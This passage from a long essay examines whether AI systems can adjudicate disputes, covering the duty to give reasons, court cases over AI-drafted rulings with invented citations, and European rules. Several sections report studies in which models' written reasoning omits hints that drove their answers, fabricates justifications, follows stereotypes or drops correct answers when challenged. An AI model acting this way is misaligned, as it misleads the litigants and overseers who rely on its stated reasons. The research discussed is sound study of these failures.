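If a legislature authorised an AI tribunal and the tenant lost her claim for the $600 deposit, she would want to know why. Most legal systems expect judges to explain their decisions. In *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, Hendrickx (2024) calls this duty a crucial part of the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, and finds that generative AI can both strengthen and undermine it. Which effect is larger depends on what people need the reasons for.

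An explanation helps the tenant appeal. If the tribunal explains that the landlord may keep the money because she painted a wall without permission, she can produce the email in which he agreed to it. If it announces only the result, she has to guess what to challenge. She also learns from the explanation what to do differently in her next flat.

Having to give reasons also makes it harder for a judge to decide on a whim. Sometimes she finds halfway through writing that her argument doesn't work. American judges say that such an opinion "won't write", and they may change the result because of it.

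In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. "She painted a wall without permission" applies to every tenant who has done the same, so a judge who gives that reason commits herself, at least provisionally, to ruling against them as well. If the next tenant painted over mould, she must rule against him, explain why mould is different or admit that her reason was too broad. Giving reasons makes judges more consistent, but it also commits them to answers in cases they know nothing about yet.

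Many philosophers add that giving the tenant reasons, rather than only a result, shows her respect. It treats her less like an object to be processed and more like someone who can follow an argument and answer it.

Verdicts can bind people without reasons. Juries in English and American criminal trials usually give none, and the US Supreme Court rarely explains why it declines to hear a case. Critics of AI adjudicators therefore can't claim that an unexplained verdict is always worthless. But a jury gives its verdict after a public trial in which the defendant heard the evidence and the prosecution had to persuade a group of people. An AI's unexplained output doesn't follow such a process unless somebody provides one.

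### Reporting, justifying and standing behind a ruling

"Giving reasons" covers several acts. The marketplace's AI adjudicator might issue this ruling on the buyer's message: "The buyer mentioned the seller's shop, named a day and gave no innocent reason for coming. A reasonable seller would feel threatened. The message is a violation."

This explanation correctly reports what caused the decision only if the features it cites influenced the system. An engineer could check by correcting the buyer's clumsy English, changing nothing else, and running the case again. If the system now finds no violation, the clumsy English made the difference and the explanation was false.

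The same text could still be a good justification, because a moderator who knew nothing about the system could read the message and the rule and agree that a reasonable seller would feel threatened. Conversely, a ruling that the message "resembles 400 earlier messages, most of which moderators condemned" might describe exactly how the system reached its answer but justify very little, because the buyer has to answer for his own message, not for what other people wrote.

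Standing behind a justification takes longer than giving one, because it means accepting what follows from it. A week later, for example, a seller might write to a buyer who left a bad review, "I know where you live, and I'll call round on Friday." Whoever stands behind the earlier ruling has to condemn this message too, explain the difference, or withdraw the ruling and lift the suspension. A model with no record of the first case can do none of this. Giving it the record would help, but standing behind a ruling also means not dropping it just because someone objects, and the model might still do that. Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that chatbots often abandoned correct answers when a user merely asked whether they were sure.

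### Does a model's written reasoning show what drove its answer?

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this working "faithful" if it reflects what actually produced the answer. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American research and advocacy group, warns that nothing guarantees that a model's explanation of itself is faithful.

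Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint in the prompt. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, the answer placed in the question's metadata, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

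When a hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. When the hint involved unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41 per cent of the time and R1 only 19 per cent. Unfaithful explanations, which left the hint out, were longer on average than faithful ones, so lack of space wasn't the problem. Both models were also less faithful on harder questions. Anthropic tried training a model on tasks that required more reasoning. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

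In a tribunal, the equivalent of a hint might be a note in the file that another official had found the tenant dishonest. The ruling could discuss the lease and the painted wall at length without mentioning the note, even though the note determined the outcome.

These rates depend heavily on the kind of test. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used clues that were too complicated for a model to exploit without working through them in writing. The chains of thought nearly always showed that the model had used the clue. This is more reassuring for people who monitor AI systems for elaborate plots than for litigants, because a model can react to a foreign name or a famous law firm without working anything out in writing.

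Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and, separately, whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, is making up at least one argument to fit its answer. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in 13 per cent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04 per cent when it could reason first. The same Claude model usually did not mention Anthropic's hints, so a good result on one test of faithfulness is weak evidence of how a model will do on others.

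An older experiment is closer to adjudication. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 short stories about two people and asked which of them had done something wrong. The stories contained only weak evidence, and the researchers swapped it between the two people to see whether the models would switch their accusations. Sometimes a model accused the same person both times, in line with a social stereotype, and justified the accusation with whichever detail fit.

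None of these rates was measured on a model that a court would buy in late 2026, and newer models could be better or worse. The method is more useful than the numbers because anyone with access to an AI adjudicator could take its past cases, change a detail that shouldn't matter, and see whether the result changes while the stated reasons stay the same.

### Reasons without a reasoner

Even perfect scores on these tests wouldn't satisfy critics who think a reason must come from a person. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) argues that many official decisions require human beings to give a rationale that responds to the arguments people have made.

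His main example is a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the documents and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee then signs or revises the recommendation. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

That saving is hard to reconcile with proper review. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a one-hour hearing produces about 9,000 words, which would take most people more than half an hour to read. A referee with five minutes has to trust the tool's account of what the witnesses said. If that account is wrong, an appeal may not help the claimant, because the court that reviews these rulings can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

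Supporters might compare the tool to a law clerk who drafts for a judge. Pasquale thinks the comparison fails because a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while generative AI only predicts the next piece of text. This is the weaker half of his argument, because next-token prediction is a way of producing text, and whether an argument about a lease is sound doesn't depend on how it was produced.

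His better point is that the clerk wouldn't be enough either. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian minister had to consider submissions about land that First Nations women held sacred, and he relied on a summary of them. The court held that staff could help him find the facts and arguments, but the law required him to know what they were and weigh them himself. Even a perfectly accurate summary would have left him considering somebody else's view of the submissions. The objection to Nevada's referees is then much the same whether a machine or a junior colleague wrote the draft, because it concerns judges who don't weigh the case themselves. It has less force against a system that a legislature has openly appointed to decide, since no official then claims to have considered the case.

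Pasquale accepts that some decisions don't need a human reasoner. If a camera films a driver going through a red light, he considers a computer's description of the event a sufficient explanation. He also accepts automated fishing licences, if applicants can appeal to a person without much delay. He thinks such cases are relatively rare in government. When a minister receives 700 pages of submissions, he expects the minister to read the arguments that could decide the case, but not every page.

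It is hard to tell afterwards whether an official thought about a case. The law professor Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" and doubts that they would work well, partly because nobody has a clear definition of rubber-stamping. The design of the tool can help a little. Notice & Comment, an American blog on administrative law, suggests that an agency is on firmer legal ground if it picks one of three possible regulations that an AI sets out with their pros and cons than if it adopts a single AI proposal without further explanation. A Nevada referee could likewise receive the best arguments for approving the claim and for denying it, with no recommendation. She would then have to choose, although this would take her longer than five minutes.

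Others see human authorship as part of what a judgment is. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira's argument that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case and can defend it. He adds that statistical systems can't supply one because their outputs are correlations. That is plainly true of a risk score but less clear for an LLM that quotes the tenant's lease and the landlord's email, though the hint experiments give grounds to doubt that the quoted material determined the verdict. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026), which concerns construction disputes, also treats adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgment. It argues that humans and AI deciding together is a greater threat than AI deciding alone, because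 joint decisions could empty the idea of judgment of its meaning while a human still signs them.

### Could a trained system respond to a norm at all?

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) claims that today's LLMs can't stand behind a reason because of how developers train them. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns from those rankings to score answers, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher scores. Each score combines accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety into a single number.

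Sarma thinks that a system must meet two conditions before a norm can govern it. It must have some limits that it won't trade for anything else, and a mechanism that stops it when it is about to cross one. That mechanism must stop it because crossing is forbidden, not because stopping would score better. A very large penalty for crossing doesn't meet the first condition, since a large enough gain could still outweigh it. Sarma concludes that a system built to maximise one number can meet neither condition, so no norm governs it even though it writes like someone who follows norms. The paper compares a courtroom recording with a witness who can also produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene" but, unlike the recording, can break a duty to tell the truth.

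This would matter a great deal for adjudication. A judge who discovers that the key document is a forgery has to stop, however persuasive her draft ruling is. If no LLM could stop for that reason, LLMs would only be imitating a judge's reasoning when they discussed what the evidence permits.

The step from training to behaviour is doubtful, though. The score shapes the model during training, but the finished model doesn't normally write a ruling by calculating a score for each possible one and choosing the highest. Natural selection also works on something close to a single quantity, reproductive success, and it produced people who keep promises even when doing so is somewhat against their interests. Sarma distinguishes people, who optimise some of the time, from systems that do nothing else, but whether a trained LLM belongs in the second group is the point in dispute.

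Sarma's own illustration also has a counterexample. Sarma says that an autopilot whose instruments contradict one another carries on smoothly, while a human pilot feels alarm and stops. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched itself off when its airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Sarma could answer that the autopilot was following a rule that engineers had written, not responding to a norm. But an AI adjudicator with a similar rule, to stop and call a person whenever a document failed an authenticity check, would protect the parties much as a conscientious judge would.

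Judges also routinely trade values such as privacy and free speech against one another, so most of their work can't depend on limits that nobody may trade away. A more modest version of Sarma's claim is easier to accept, namely that training on people's ratings rewards answers that look right to the raters, which may teach a model to sound more certain than it should. Sarma also predicts that professionals who check AI output under pressure to meet targets will turn into box-tickers, which is a fair description of the risk in Nevada.

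### Defending the inference

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that courts and agencies that use AI still have a duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, though AI sometimes makes that duty harder to satisfy. He points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which civil servants reviewed claims flagged by an algorithm but couldn't see why it had flagged them, so they couldn't have defended the suspicion.

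Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make a similar argument in more technical detail in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. An institution that relies on an AI's claim about a person should be able to show that the system measures what it is supposed to measure, that the evidence supports the relationship the system asserts, and that this relationship holds for the people the system judges. Accurate predictions alone are not enough to show any of these.

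A benefits office shows why. It wants to know how far missed appointments, X₁, indicate fraud, and it has records of past fraud findings, Y. Inspectors visit some districts more than others, which is X₂. If the true relationship is

Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε

and the office leaves inspections out of its model, the weight b₁ that the model gives to missed appointments will be off by

b₁ − β₁ = β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

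In an invented example, each missed appointment goes with a 1-point rise in the chance of a fraud finding (β₁ = 0.01), and living in a heavily inspected district adds 20 points (β₂ = 0.20). People in those districts also miss more appointments, so the fraction on the right is 0.2. The error is 0.20 × 0.2, or 4 points, so the model counts each missed appointment as 5 points instead of the true 1. It may still predict findings well. If a claimant asks why the office suspects her, "because you missed three appointments" accurately reports what the model did, but it is mostly wrong as a justification, since 12 of the 15 points come from where the inspectors go.

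More data of the same kind won't always fix such problems. Moderators might have found harassment in 700 of 1,000 messages like the buyer's. Perhaps 700 writers meant to frighten somebody. Or perhaps 400 did, and the moderators condemned the other 300 out of caution. Mukundan and colleagues express this as

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

where o is what the records show, z is what they don't show, such as the writer's intention, and q is an assumption about how the two are connected. Different choices of q fit the same records equally well. A system that forecasts the moderators' findings perfectly has therefore not shown that the buyer meant to frighten the seller. To defend that claim, the marketplace would need other evidence, such as his earlier messages or his own explanation.

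Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions record all this in a "Validity Case", which states the claim, the evidence for it, the uses it supports and what happens if the evidence fails. For an AI adjudicator, the remedies could include reopening old rulings. Human courts rarely meet such a demanding standard. Magistrates, for example, don't have to prove that they can tell when people from other countries are lying, though perhaps they should.

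The person who loses also needs some of this evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She now knows why she lost, but she can't verify the score, try other inputs or produce evidence against it. Stewart identifies five ways a challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail, and argues that most reforms deal with only one, opacity. *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function* (Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2026) warns that opaque court systems can stop litigants from contesting vital evidence and legal points.

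American courts can set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". In practice, an agency must connect the facts it found to the choice it made. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026), scholars who study how hard this test is to apply have assumed human decision-makers.

### Human judges rationalise too

Defenders of AI adjudication can accept nearly all the evidence about unfaithful reasoning and still ask why it matters, since people also do badly on similar tests. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best, and they strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

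Judges are unlikely to be immune. A dislike of damages caps may well have influenced some of the judges in the car accident experiment whose rulings never mentioned the cap. Courtney Cox, a law professor, says on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that machines may struggle to explain their decisions, but so do humans, especially judges who are unsure what they ought to do (Frazier and Cox, 2026). Institutions can be opaque too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how, starting in the nineteenth century, American agencies grew so scientifically sophisticated that elected bodies couldn't easily understand them.

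Courts assess a judge's justification and mostly ignore how she arrived at it. An appeal court reads the trial judge's opinion and the record, and upholds the decision if the reasons are good enough. Similarly, a mathematical proof is valid however its author came up with it. If this is the right way to treat human opinions, it seems arbitrary to insist that an AI's opinion also be an accurate account of how the AI produced it. Volokh's persuasion test relies on much the same idea.

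Software can do part of the checking. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that compares the explanation for a decision with the law. It assesses whether the explanation is legally admissible, not whether the decision itself was correct, and it can locate where the explanation conflicts with the law. Running this check doesn't require knowing what caused the decision.

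This reply is convincing for plain cases. If the lease forbids painting and the tenant painted without permission, the reasons support the ruling no matter what produced it. She can appeal on the basis of the text, and she knows what to do next time.

Borderline cases are harder, because a competent writer can justify either result. Unlike a valid proof, a respectable opinion that the Saturday message was harassment doesn't rule out the opposite conclusion. The opinion may not reveal what decided the case. Suppose the system judges 200 borderline messages, half of them in clumsy English, with no other relevant difference between the halves. If it condemns 70 of the clumsy ones and 40 of the others, each of its 110 opinions might survive an appeal, and no one who read them one at a time would notice the unfairness.

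Human judges can hide the same pattern, so this is no reason to prefer them. The AI has one advantage, since researchers can run it again on all 200 messages with the English corrected, which they can't do with a judge who remembers the cases. But they need access to the exact version of the model that made the rulings, which vendors may refuse. Without that access, the comparison with human judges becomes much less favourable to the AI, because it can write hundreds of thousands of opinions with the same hidden flaw before anyone suspects it.

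Having to give reasons also restrains an AI less than it restrains a judge. A judge who finds that an opinion "won't write" has a reason to reconsider the result. A fluent model can write an acceptable opinion for almost any result, so it will seldom have this difficulty, and whoever reads the opinion afterwards has to provide the restraint.

The marketplace could build Schauer's commitment to later cases into the system by storing every ruling, giving the system the relevant ones each time, and requiring it to follow them or explain the difference. The system might do this more thoroughly than a human judge with a poor memory. But the commitment would belong to the marketplace. If a vendor replaced the model and the new one ignored the old rulings, the old model couldn't object, and the new one wouldn't be breaking any commitment it had made.

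The reply is weakest as an answer to the concern about respect. A defender can reasonably say that giving the tenant an argument she can test shows her more respect than having a bored official sign a form. Some tenants would probably agree, but others would want someone to be answerable to them for the argument, and a sound text doesn't give them that. A named official could be answerable if she read the ruling, was willing to discuss it and had the power to withdraw it. If she spent 20 minutes on each case, 10,000 rulings a month would take about 3,300 hours, or the full-time work of some 20 people.

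## Is there a right to be judged by a human being?

An official's signature on a ruling is worth little if the official didn't decide the case. In 2026, courts in Quebec and South Africa each dealt with a ruling that a person had signed but AI may have written.

### A Quebec award with invented authorities

In the Quebec case, Centre de Santé Osman, a company that housed and cared for adults on behalf of Montreal's public health service, believed the service owed it about C$1.2 million for beds it had kept available. The service gave its final refusal in November 2021. Osman then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ, the association that represented it, didn't send one until August 2024. The parties chose an arbitrator from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

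Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and Judge Martin Sheehan annulled it on 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The arbitrator had relied in his own reasoning on one article, three court judgments and one earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the other four didn't exist. The reference numbers he gave for the three judgments belonged to unrelated cases.

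Quebec law doesn't list the use of AI as a reason to annul an award, but it allows annulment when an arbitrator departs significantly from the procedure the parties agreed on. These parties had agreed that this arbitrator would decide, and the judge concluded that he had handed over his authority and given up checking the result. The judge supported this with the maxim "he who decides must hear", meaning that a litigant has been heard only if the person who heard her also decides her case. The Canadian lawyer Sookman treats the maxim as the basis of the ruling, but its role was probably smaller. The applicants had withdrawn their separate argument about the right to be heard, and the judge used the maxim to help explain why arbitrators can't delegate.

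The arbitrator may well have reached the right result. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice period in a construction contract, and a judge can't annul an award merely because the arbitrator misread the law. So the ruling was mainly about who may decide. The outcome still mattered a little, because a trivial breach of procedure isn't enough for annulment. A party could reasonably think that an arbitrator who had searched for these cases and not found them would have reconsidered.

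Without expert evidence, the judge inferred that the arbitrator had more likely than not used AI. Invented citations are good evidence that AI wrote part of an award and that nobody checked it, but weaker evidence about who chose the result, since the arbitrator could have decided at the hearing and then asked a chatbot for support. The judge's reasoning partly covers this possibility. He treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, because people often discover as they write that their first impression was wrong. On that view, an arbitrator who delegates the writing also delegates some of the decision, even if he picked the winner himself.

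The judge did not rule out help from clerks, researchers and translators, and said that minor uses of AI might not justify annulment. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have previously annulled an award written by AI. The Quebec provision closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, so courts elsewhere may follow the ruling.

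It protects the parties' agreement, though, not a general right to a human arbitrator. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* points out that parties could agree to let an AI system decide everything, and asks what grounds the loser would then have for a challenge. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* argues that English courts should refuse to enforce such an agreement, partly because English law treats an arbitrator's authority as personal. The parties might reply that they never appointed an arbitrator, and that their contract ties the outcome to the AI's output just as many contracts tie interest to the Bank of England's base rate. The paper answers that a base rate is a fact to look up, while the AI would be choosing between rival claims. It would let parties settle after seeing an AI's answer but not bind themselves to it in advance. That distinction is workable, but it assumes that only a person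 can decide between rival claims, which is the point in dispute.

### A South African judge's warning

In the South African case, a wealthy, divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer who sits as a judge temporarily, ordered that they stay. In March 2026, he ruled that his order would apply while the father tried to appeal. The father's lawyers checked this second judgment and found 11 faulty references, though the appeal court's own list has 12. Some real cases had the wrong citation, and some quotations came from a different case than the one cited. The judge cited one case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs, but it didn't exist. The mother's lawyer hadn't supplied any of these references.

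In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the High Court of South Africa dismissed the father's appeal on 31 July, so the children stayed where they were. Two of the judges declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately, calling AI the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe reference. Opperman made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to answer. Opperman added that if a machine had been the true decision-maker, this would have breached section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court or another independent and impartial tribunal or forum.

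That remark isn't binding on later courts, because the result didn't depend on it. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* predicts that it will be persuasive anyway, and says it is correct. South Africa's constitution provides for a suitably qualified "woman or man" to become a judicial officer, who must then take an oath. This is a good argument for requiring judges to be human, but it is less convincing for the other tribunals and forums that section 34 allows, so a legislature might still be able to send parking disputes to an AI tribunal.

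Opperman dealt with the faulty references by considering the question afresh under real law, and reached the same result as the acting judge. Four weeks earlier, in a stricter ruling that Opperman quotes, India's Supreme Court had held that a decision relying on invented AI material is no decision at all, even if the material had no effect on the outcome. The Indian rule is easy to apply because nobody has to prove who made the decision. But it could have forced the South African family to start again in the middle of a school year, even though all three appeal judges thought the order was right.

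### Proving that a machine decided

The right that Opperman described would be very hard to enforce. Judges' drafts and deliberations are confidential, and South African courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is cogent evidence that they haven't. Webber Wentzel point out that the best place to look for such evidence is the drafting process, which litigants can't see. The father's lawyers had a list of undisputed errors, but it didn't lead to a finding.

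Invented citations also expose only judges who use AI carelessly. If a judge lets a good model decide the case and then checks every reference, the losing party will find no sign of it. As models invent fewer cases, the right to a human judge will become harder to enforce, even if more judges are breaching it.

The judge in Quebec used confidentiality as an argument against delegation. Once an arbitrator is considering his decision, he may not discuss the case with outsiders, so the award should reflect only his own opinion. This confidentiality also hides breaches of the right to be judged by a human being.

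South Africa may soon require judges to disclose any material contribution that generative AI makes to a court document, including which tool they used and what it did, according to media reports about the judiciary's unpublished draft policy. Disclosure would give an appeal court something to examine, but a judge who has secretly delegated a decision to AI has an obvious reason not to disclose it. Courts could also keep sealed logs of their own AI tools and open them only for a disciplinary inquiry, though the logs wouldn't cover a chatbot on the judge's phone.

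### What the written rules forbid

Most written rules regulate AI as an assistant and don't say whether a legislature could let it decide cases.

| Rule | Binding law? | Treatment of AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Yes | Bans some fully automated decisions, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No explicit ban on AI judges; regulates assistance |
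| Council of Europe guidelines, December 2025 | No | Regulate assistance |
| England and Wales judicial guidance, October 2025 | No | Regulates assistance; judges remain responsible |
| Canadian Judicial Council guidelines, September 2024 | No | Tell judges never to delegate decisions |
| New Zealand court guidelines, December 2023 | No | Regulate assistance |

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a general right to a human decision. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. But it makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A parliament could therefore authorise an AI tribunal. Criminal investigations and prosecutions fall under a separate EU directive instead of the GDPR,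 with a similar rule and exception.

People can often demand human review of an automated decision, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* says there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that review. European regulators have said only that a token review isn't enough. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling could matter for a marketplace whose moderators approve automated forecasts with little thought.

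The AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they help judges research facts and law or apply the law to the facts, or if they play a similar role in arbitration. High-risk systems must allow for human oversight, among other requirements. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for court systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

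*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* describes the Act as standing "squarely against" fully replacing human judges. That may be too strong, because the Act's list of banned practices doesn't include AI judges. The statement that final decisions must remain human comes from a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but doesn't prohibit anything by itself.

The guidance documents differ on whether judges must disclose their use of AI. Under the Council of Europe's guidelines, parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling generative AI helped with. Judges in England and Wales generally don't have to describe their preparatory work, and New Zealand's judges don't have to disclose that they used a chatbot.

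England also lets software make a minor judicial decision. When someone admits a debt in the online money claims service but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a judge reconsiders them only if a party asks. This is consistent with telling judges not to delegate, because no judge pretends to have made the decision.

Canada has the bluntest guidelines, which forbid judges from delegating their authority to decide cases to a computer program, however capable it is. China's highest court similarly forbids AI from replacing judges. But a rule against judges giving away their power doesn't show that it would be wrong for a legislature to give that power to an AI, so the case against AI judges has to rest on moral arguments.

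### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that it matters whether people who judge others could be judged in turn, which they call role-reversibility. For example, a juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could face a jury herself. She has reason to think "that could be me", and her verdict is part of how a community governs itself. An AI system can't go to prison for theft. They say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, and they intend this as a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines produce better results by every measure.

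Human judges often fall short of this ideal. A judge who owns a large house will probably never face eviction, and a judge of 60 can't be tried as a juvenile. Judges are also generally immune from being sued over their rulings. The criminal jury, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example, fits the ideal much better than most courts. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that a wealthy judge is at least somewhat vulnerable to the law, while an AI isn't vulnerable at all.

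In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues that role-reversibility serves other goals, which a society with AI judges might achieve in another way. Democracies may need it only as long as their judges are human. One such goal could be stopping judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves. An AI has no house or career to protect, and a legislature could require its members' cases to go before the same system as everyone else's. The people who control the system would then have a reason to keep it fair. This seems a good substitute if role-reversibility matters because it restrains judges, but it doesn't help if a verdict has to be an act of self-rule, because nobody subject to the law would be giving the verdict.

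### Condemnation by a machine

A criminal conviction publicly blames the defendant, in addition to imposing hardship. In 1965, the philosopher Joel Feinberg used this public blame to distinguish punishments from mere penalties, such as parking tickets. A penalty doesn't express condemnation, even when it hurts more than a small punishment would.

If condemnation has to come from a member of the community, an AI's guilty verdict could be accurate and still fail to condemn anyone. Similarly, a recorded apology for a late train can be accurate about the delay even though nobody is sorry.

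In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti makes a related argument about juries. Jurors have ties to the defendant, the victim and others the crime affected, and they feel the weight of possibly hurting an innocent person. Chakravarti says an AI considers how much uncertainty there is, whereas jurors must also consider what kind, since some doubts call for more discussion and others mean the evidence isn't good enough. The article draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the "reasonable doubt" standard to medieval Christians' fear of usurping God's role as judge. Requiring a unanimous verdict let 12 jurors share the moral responsibility.

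The claim about uncertainty is open to doubt. An LLM can already explain that a case is weak because a witness is missing, and a court could ask it what further evidence would help. Anguish also doesn't make jurors accurate. The argument that somebody should take responsibility for condemning a person is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what AI can do.

That argument doesn't require a jury of neighbours, though. Professional judges convict people without juries in much of the world, and international tribunals convict people from countries where none of the judges has lived. If those verdicts count as condemnation, it must be enough that the judge can speak for some community whose rules the defendant broke.

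### Mercy and practical wisdom

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. One way to support the claim about automation is to think of mercy as a choice: a merciful judge could rightly impose the full sentence but decides not to. If a program takes a fifth off every remorseful defendant's sentence, each of them is entitled to the reduction, and the program is only applying a rule.

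This argument is more convincing about a fixed formula than about an LLM, which can respond to an unusual story without following a formula. Some newer models treated the two defendants in the war-crimes experiment differently, but it is hard to tell whether that was something like mercy or just bias. Human mercy raises the same question, because when a judge spares a young man because he reminds her of her son, her mercy to him is unfair to the next defendant.

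The Quebec Superior Court judge gave a different reason for doubting that AI can exercise discretion. He wrote that computer programs are too rigid because they follow programmed logic to a predetermined result. He then warned that AI works statistically and reproduces whatever seems most likely. The second description fits LLMs much better, and it suggests that a pull towards the typical case is a greater danger than rigidity.

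Defenders of human judges also appeal to practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), which includes the ability to see what matters in a particular case. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready for, and that automated decisions rely too much on whatever is easy to quantify. An LLM can read the parts of a case that nobody has quantified, though this doesn't show that it will weigh them correctly.

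People can ask for individual treatment without asking for a human judge. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that whether a data-driven rule treats someone fairly depends on how far it considers them as an individual, how uncertain its result is and how much harm it could do. A rule that is good enough to choose which advert someone sees may not be good enough to decide whether they go to prison. An AI adjudicator could meet this standard if it considered each person's circumstances carefully and passed uncertain, high-stakes cases to a human.

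Re and Solow-Niederman worry that AI adjudication could change what people expect of courts. They contrast "equitable justice", which leaves room for discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", which favours standard rules. They expect AI to encourage a shift towards codified justice, which would in turn favour the use of AI, with the greatest impact in areas such as criminal justice and appeals. After a generation of consistent rulings, people might come to see mercy as an error.

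### Somebody to listen

Webber Wentzel conclude that the right to be heard requires a person to be listening. Part of being heard is that what you say can change the result. An AI can meet that condition, and engineers can test whether it does. In a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, for example, they can run the case again without the landlord's email and see whether the result changes.

But people also want someone to recognise what has happened to them, and better rulings from an AI would not provide that. A family describing how their daughter died may want a representative of the community to hear and understand it, even if their account doesn't change the sentence.

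Human courts often don't listen to defendants either. Since 2015, England has allowed a single magistrate to convict people of minor offences, such as watching television without a licence, from the documents alone. The defendant needn't attend, and the magistrate may spend only a few minutes on the case. Replacing that magistrate with an AI would take away little of the defendant's chance to be heard. Some people will see this as a reason to automate such cases, and others as a reason to bring back proper hearings.

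### A right to a better machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for the right. A human decision might be more accurate, let people take part and give their reasons, give each case individual, reasoned consideration, or avoid harmful effects on society. Huq concludes that none justifies a general right. Because people choose an algorithm's data and design, a dispute about "human decisions" is about when a person should be involved. He instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that would include due process, privacy and equality.

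One of Huq's examples shows the harm that insisting on human decisions can do. In 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. Another example shows why people still want human judgment. An Arkansas woman couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and nobody found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes Huq as saying that we should aim for "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

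In statistics, a system is calibrated if its scores match how often the thing it predicts turns out to be true, which is also how the marketplace could check its predictor's 70 per cent forecasts:

P(V = 1 | S = s) = s

Here S is the system's score and V is 1 if there was a violation.

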